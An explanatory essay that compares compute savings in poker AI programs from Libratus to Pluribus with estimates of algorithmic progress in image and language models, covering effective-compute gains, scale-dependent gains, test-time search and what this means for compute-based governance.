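In Fog of War chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to, which makes it difficult even to define the position for a search. Poker players all see the same bets and board cards, so they agree on which hands are possible, but a Fog of War player doesn't know what the opponent can see. To plan for the opponent's replies, the program has to include positions that the opponent thinks possible, even some that its own observations rule out. In those positions, the opponent would also have to consider which positions the program might not have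 ruled out, and so on. Listing every position consistent with common knowledge quickly becomes impossible. Brown and colleagues named a similar game, Recon Chess, as one that ReBeL could not handle for this reason.

In a 2025 paper on search without common knowledge, Brian Hu Zhang and Tuomas Sandholm reported a superhuman program for this game. Its method, knowledge-limited subgame solving, cuts off this chain of beliefs about beliefs after a few steps and leaves the more remote positions out of the search. Sokota and colleagues suggest that similar ideas could improve Ataraxos, whose search makes only one update per move and so gains less and less from extra computation.

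The result shows that search can work with very little common knowledge. It doesn't provide another measure of savings, because there was no earlier superhuman program to compare its computation with.

### Is CFR still needed?

According to Anagnostides and colleagues, the Fog of War program used the same regret-matching rule as CFR+. Ataraxos did not use CFR. It was trained with a policy-gradient method, which changes a network's probabilities directly according to how well its actions turned out. Researchers had long doubted that such methods could work in games with hidden information, and developed neural versions of CFR and other game-theoretic algorithms instead.

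Rudolph and colleagues (2026), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, tested that assumption in more than 7,000 training runs. They wrote programs to calculate exploitability exactly in five large games, so they did not have to rely on matches between programs. The neural methods based on CFR or on two other game-theoretic approaches did not outperform generic policy-gradient methods.

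This is strong evidence against assuming that a neural program needs CFR. But it provides little evidence about CFR with tables, which Pluribus used for its blueprint, or about search during play. The games also had to be small enough for an exact calculation, which rules out full no-limit hold'em.

*Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026) extends the evidence to that game. Its method, MMPO, learns a continuous range of bet sizes, so the program doesn't need a fixed list of bets or a rule for rounding to them. After four days of training, and without any search, it scored 28 mbb/game more against Slumbot than Slumbot would have scored against itself with the same cards. Local best response lost 1,623 mbb/game to it, which is good evidence that MMPO lacks the weaknesses this test can detect, but not that it lacks others. Slumbot doesn't search either,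 so the result doesn't show how MMPO would do against ReBeL or Libratus.

Policy-gradient programs can also use safe subgame solving. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) keeps training the network from the current position, using hidden cards drawn from a model of what the players may hold. As in Libratus, the opponent can either enter the subgame or take a fixed payoff, which is based on the network's estimate of what the opponent's hand was worth. The method requires only a small change to the training code and does not use CFR.

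## What does poker add to estimates of algorithmic progress?

People who forecast AI try to separate the progress that comes from larger computers from the progress that comes from better methods. For the second kind they use the effective-compute gain, the factor by which a better algorithm cuts the computation needed for the same performance:

$$G=\frac{C_{\text{old}}}{C_{\text{new}}}\quad\text{at equal performance.}$$

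A $G$-fold gain over $t$ years averages $G^{1/t}$-fold a year. The 480-fold drop in computation from Libratus's blueprint to Pluribus's looks like such a gain, and a faster one than the usual figures for image or language models.

### How researchers estimate it for images and language

The easiest way to estimate algorithmic progress is to pick one old result and measure how little computation can now reproduce it. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown (not the Noam Brown who built Libratus) chose AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019, matching AlexNet's performance took 1/44 of the original training computation, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), so the computation needed fell about 1.7-fold a year.

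Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others fitted a formula to hundreds of past language models in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, halving about every eight months. But newer models tend to have both better algorithms and more computation, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this could reduce the estimated total progress about tenfold.

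Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to avoid the problem by first measuring what computation does on its own:

1. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using 1,324 test scores. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability, and the score follows an S-shaped curve on either side.
2. They compared models of different sizes from the same family, trained with the same methods and data. Within a family, capability $c$ should rise with training computation $F$ as $c=k\ln F+b$, so these comparisons give $k$.
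3. They used that $k$ to work out $b$, the quality of the algorithms, for every other model.
4. They measured how fast $b$ rose among the most capable models.

If two models are equally capable, $k\ln F_{\text{old}}+b_{\text{old}}=k\ln F_{\text{new}}+b_{\text{new}}$, and therefore

$$\frac{F_{\text{old}}}{F_{\text{new}}}=\exp\left(\frac{b_{\text{new}}-b_{\text{old}}}{k}\right).$$

They found that $b$ rose by 0.297 a year and that $k$ averaged 0.168, which gives a gain of about sixfold a year. Because $k$ is a small number inside an exponential, modest changes in it matter a great deal. Only three families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's LLaMA:

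| Family used to measure $k$ | $k$ | Gain per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

Ho and colleagues distrusted the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no good reason to leave it out, so the range is 1-fold to 50-fold. Tracking the models with the best algorithms at each date, instead of the most capable models, raises the central estimate to about ninefold.

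Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. Calculating a yearly rate of algorithmic progress from that figure would also require knowing how much computation the methods of 2025 would have used to reach the same performance.

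### Poker's yearly rate

Libratus played its match in January 2017 and Pluribus in June 2019, about 2.4 years later. A 480-fold fall over that time is

$$480^{1/2.4}\approx13$$

a year, which means that the computation halved every 3.2 months. This is about twice the central estimate for language models, but well inside their range of 1 to 50. So even at face value, it isn't evidence that poker programs improved faster.

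The rate also depends heavily on what goes into it:

| Comparison with Pluribus | Ratio | Years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything Libratus used, including experiments | 2,000 | 2.4 | 24-fold |
| Libratus's blueprint | 480 | 2.4 | 13-fold |
| Libratus's blueprint, without idle cores | 240 | 2.4 | 10-fold |
| Blueprint, search and repairs for a 120,000-hand match | 140 | 2.4 | 8-fold |
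| Claudico, the losing program of 2015 | 160 to 240 | 4.1 | 3.5- to 3.8-fold |
| Only the estimated savings from faster training | 6 | 2.4 | 2.1-fold |

The last row includes only the two changes that sped up Pluribus's training itself, linear weighting and better pruning. On that narrow definition of an algorithm, poker's rate is close to the older estimates for language models. Most of the 13-fold rate comes from the smaller blueprint that search during play made possible. Whether that counts as algorithmic progress is partly a matter of definition, but it seems odd to leave out search, the most important idea.

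Core hours also can't be compared directly unless the programs play the same game equally well. Libratus used several times as much computation as Claudico, but this doesn't mean algorithms got worse between 2015 and 2017, because Libratus beat professionals and Claudico lost to them. Libratus and Pluribus can't be compared directly either, because they beat professionals at different games.

Poker offers one comparison within a single game. Modicum (2018) narrowly beat Baby Tartanian8, the 2016 champion, with about 1/2,900 of the core hours before play, a reduction of more than 50-fold a year. But it also narrowly beat Slumbot, the 2018 champion, with 1/360 of the core hours, and that gain can't be expressed as a yearly rate because both programs date from the same year. The compute used by two programs of the same date can evidently differ by about as much as it fell from Libratus to Pluribus.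 A yearly rate calculated from one pair of programs therefore depends mostly on the choice of pair.

### Progress in jumps

Poker's large gains arrived in a few steps, so the average yearly rate of improvement depends heavily on the period measured. According to lecture slides from Stanford CS224R (2026), the annual computer poker contest had "turned into a competition of scaling models" before 2017. Research groups computed larger and larger strategies, called blueprints, in advance. Programs then began to search during play, and a later method for stopping that search early made much smaller blueprints good enough. The average rate is very high over a period that includes those steps, but it is probably negative from Pluribus to ReBeL a year later, since ReBeL gave up shortcuts to be more general.

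Language models may have improved in a similar way. Gundlach and colleagues removed individual improvements from a small modern model, retrained it and measured how much more computation it needed. Most of the improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of 1.5. They then compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced after 2017. When they extrapolated to 2023 training runs, this replacement accounted for 72% of the total efficiency gain they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

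They also found that savings from separate changes don't multiply. Multiplying the separate gains in their tests would give a 21.7-fold gain, but the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold gain. The savings that Brown and Sandholm estimated for Pluribus don't multiply either.

More recent evidence for jumps is less clear. Ho and colleagues found that the best language models improved almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. That is consistent with a jump, but the change came several months before the first reasoning models, which use extra computation to work through a problem before answering. Their method also found an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

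### Gains that grow with scale

So far $G$ has been a single number. Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a function $f(C)$: the new algorithm needs $C/f(C)$ to match what the old one achieves with computation $C$. Suppose that the old algorithm's error falls as $aC^{-\alpha}$ and the new one's as $a'C^{-\beta}$, where $\beta$ is larger. Setting the two errors equal gives

$$f(C)=\left(\frac{a}{a'}\right)^{1/\beta}C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}.$$

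The exponent on $C$ is positive, so the gain grows with the size of the training run. In their experiments, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a modest target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They estimate the total gain from all the changes they studied at about 3,400-fold at the scale of 2023, but under 100-fold at small scales.

This conflicts with *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which tested whether the exponents had changed over time and judged the effect negligible. Gundlach and colleagues' evidence on this point is more direct because they trained both designs themselves. However, their largest model had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 figure requires extrapolating far beyond that, so a small error in the LSTM's exponent would change the figure a lot.

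The choice of baseline matters more when gains depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers that use "mixture of experts", a technique in which only part of the network works on each input. For the same models, the gain grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at twofold when measured against ordinary Transformers, which means zero yearly growth.

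Poker has clear examples of gains that grow with the difficulty of the task. In random games, CFR+'s advantage over CFR grew with the accuracy required. This is the closest parallel to Gundlach and colleagues' result, because the game stays the same and only the target changes. Other gains depend on the size of the game. The memory that CFR saves over linear programming, for example, is small in Kuhn poker and enormous in hold'em. (Not every gain grows, though. The benefit of updating players in turn shrank as liar's dice got larger.)

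If language-model gains depend on large training runs, companies with the most computers benefit most from new algorithms. Poker's gains depended on the game being large, but a small computer was enough to get them. For example, limiting how far ahead the program searches helps more in hold'em than in a toy game, and Modicum could do it on four cores.

The distinction affects forecasts of what happens if AI takes over AI research. Economists usually infer algorithmic progress from the growth in capability that computation does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) warns that this method breaks down when new algorithms need larger training runs to show their value, because a sudden leap in algorithms would then have to wait for more computers. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the resulting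 error is small if companies measure progress often. In his invented example, a company trains a model with $10^{25}$ operations one year and another with $3\times10^{25}$ the next. If the old methods would have needed $10^{26}$ operations to match the new model, the gain is about 3.3-fold, whereas it might be 2.5-fold with computation held at the first year's level.

Poker researchers can't make either calculation for Libratus and Pluribus, because nobody has published how each program's strength varies with the amount of computation. They would need to know how strong Libratus's methods would be with 12,400 core hours, or Pluribus's with 6 million.

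### Moving computation from training to play

The standard gain counts training only. This works for AlexNet, since two image classifiers of similar size need similar computation to label a picture. It fails when a new method trains less and then thinks longer. If $T$ is the computation before play, $p$ the computation per hand and $N$ the number of hands, a fairer measure is

$$G(N)=\frac{T_{\text{old}}+Np_{\text{old}}}{T_{\text{new}}+Np_{\text{new}}}.$$

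Modicum's search used about 80 core seconds per hand, while Baby Tartanian8 and Slumbot mostly just looked up their moves. Treating those lookups as free gives:

| Hands played | Gain over Baby Tartanian8 | Gain over Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,900 | 360 |
| 120,000 | 590 | 74 |
| 1 million | 87 | 11 |
| 11 million | 8 | 1 |
| 90 million | 1 | 0.12 |

For a match against people, Modicum needs far fewer computing resources by any measure. For a website that deals tens of millions of hands, Slumbot's approach would use less processing, although it needs 2 terabytes of memory. Any efficiency gain therefore depends on how much people use the system. This matters more for language models, which answer far more requests than poker programs play hands.

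Noam Brown has publicly drawn this lesson from poker for years. In a 2023 interview with Imbue, he said language-model researchers were scaling up training while "the inference cost" (the computation a model uses to answer) "is still fixed". He later helped develop o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. According to the hosts' notes for another interview with Brown, Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, one unit of computation during use is equivalent to making the model 1,000 to 10,000 times larger.

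The Modicum matches give a rough check on that range. Modicum's blueprint took 2,900 times less computation and about 1,100 times less memory than Baby Tartanian8's, and search made up for the difference. Against Slumbot, the factors were 360 and 125. The first match gives some support to the lower end of the range, while the second suggests a smaller number. Neither match isolates the effect of search, because the programs also used different algorithms and abstractions.

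There is no reason to expect the same exchange rate elsewhere. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by Anson Ho and Arden Berg that the switch to reasoning models was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in computation for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The switch also made the models substantially more expensive to use. A tenfold gain is large, but it is a hundredth of the lower figure from poker.

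Pretraining measures can miss such gains altogether. Radar Digital reports, from Kaplan's data, that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better at pretraining than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, against 149 for o3. Part of this 12-point difference comes from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from how well its answers turn out. The evaluations also used different settings, so the difference does not isolate the effect of extra thinking.

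Extra thinking may also stop helping at some point. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) separates methods that improve only up to the amount of computation they used per task during training from methods that keep improving beyond it. Tillman thinks the second kind is more recent and that AI companies are still learning to use it. Poker search belongs to the second kind, because CFR isn't trained to run for a particular time and more passes bring it closer to the solution of the position it is working on. But more passes can't correct bad estimates from the blueprint, so the benefit eventually runs out.

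### What a comparison of final runs leaves out

Libratus used 25 million core hours, 13 million of them for experiments and evaluation. Comparing only the final training runs leaves out the computation used to find the better algorithm. If the experiments behind Pluribus took a million core hours, a number chosen only for illustration, the total would have fallen about 25-fold, which is a little under fourfold a year rather than 13-fold.

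The computation used in the final run is the relevant figure for estimating how soon others can copy an ability, because they can read the paper instead of repeating the experiments that led to it. An estimate of how much computation progress itself requires has to include those experiments.

The same gap exists for language models. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the computation that went into developing each. Among those that took significant resources, the computation required doubled every year. So finding better algorithms can take more computation over time even as using them takes less. Kaplan, who credits algorithms with most of the recent progress, still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

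Cheaper training also makes experiments cheaper, which could speed up the search for the next improvement. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress is proportional to

$$(\text{research labour})^{0.55}\times(\text{computation for experiments})^{0.45}.$$

Training a poker program came to take 480 times less compute, but testing a small improvement still took a great many hands. The same computers therefore couldn't run 480 times as many experiments, and progress would speed up by less than the factor of about 16 that this formula would give for such an increase.

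### Converting core hours into operations

None of the three estimates for image classifiers and language models includes a poker program, and all three count arithmetic operations rather than core hours.

*Estimation*, by the research group Epoch AI, explains how the group converts chip running time to a number of operations for its database of AI models. When Epoch can't count the operations from a network's design, it multiplies the time the chips ran by their peak speed and by the share of that speed the program probably achieved, typically 30% to 50% for large training runs. For older programs that worked mainly with whole numbers, it counts integer operations instead of floating-point operations.

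A processor core of the kind Pluribus used could do roughly 70 billion simple operations a second at its peak. If Pluribus had used all of that, its blueprint would have taken

$$12{,}400\times3{,}600\times7\times10^{10}\approx3\times10^{18}$$

operations. The true number must be far lower. Neural networks spend most of their time on long runs of identical multiplications, which processors do very efficiently. A sampling form of CFR jumps around in memory, looks up a few numbers, changes them and moves on, so a share of 30% to 50% would be much too high.

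Calculated the same way, the upper bound on all of Libratus's computation, including experiments, is about $6\times10^{21}$ operations. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) lists models that took more than $10^{23}$ operations to train. The list includes the Go program AlphaGo, but neither poker program could have reached that threshold.

Core hours are the better unit for comparing the two poker programs. Both ran similar code on similar processors, so the unknown share mostly cancels out. It would not cancel in a comparison with a language model, and a tenfold error in that share would be nearly as large as poker's yearly gain.

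### How far the lesson carries

The poker results may show that good algorithms can greatly reduce the computation an ability requires within a few years. Brown, Sandholm and Amos wrote in *Depth Limited Solving for Imperfect Information Games* that a program like Modicum "would have previously required a supercomputer". Stratego suggests that poker is not an isolated case. The cost of training a Stratego program fell about 500-fold in three years, or eightfold a year, even though the later program was stronger. Newer hardware explains part of the drop.

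Falling compute requirements can undermine attempts to control an ability by limiting computation. A limit set at what Libratus's blueprint needed would have been hundreds of times too high to catch Pluribus's. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) raises the same worry about Anthropic's disclosure, that agreements relying on monitoring the largest computers may not catch leading models if those models need fewer than $10^{26}$ operations.

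The other reading is that poker is a poor guide to general AI because its problem is unusually well defined. The rules are exact, so a program can calculate the result of any line of play. Simulation takes little compute, so the program can generate as much experience as it needs. For two players, theory also defines the right answer, which researchers could use to work out why chess-style search failed and what a fix had to do.

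Some of these objections are weaker than others. Pluribus's methods worked in six-player poker, even though they were not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium there. So although a known solution helps researchers invent methods, they may not need one to use them.

Exact rules and fast simulation seem more important. Pluribus could search because it could play out the rest of a hand millions of times and calculate the result each time. A language model that drafts a contract or advises a patient has no such simulator, and it learned mostly from text that people wrote. Better text can count as algorithmic progress, and poker programs that learn from self-play have no equivalent. Gundlach and colleagues cite a claimed tenfold gain from one improved dataset, while most older web datasets were within threefold of each other.

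But some of what language models do looks more like poker. Tillman writes that models most commonly use extra computation to reason at length, which they learn to do on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. A program can attempt these tasks many times and find out each time whether it succeeded. If poker's pattern carries over anywhere, it should be to tasks like these.

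The drop in computation from Libratus to Pluribus overstates algorithmic progress for two further reasons. First, people discuss these programs because the drop was so large, and a game in which training computation hardly changed would not attract a comparison. Second, Pluribus needed less computation partly because its blueprint covers only one game with one starting stack, and a general system can't save computation that way. The more general ReBeL probably took much more computation than Pluribus.
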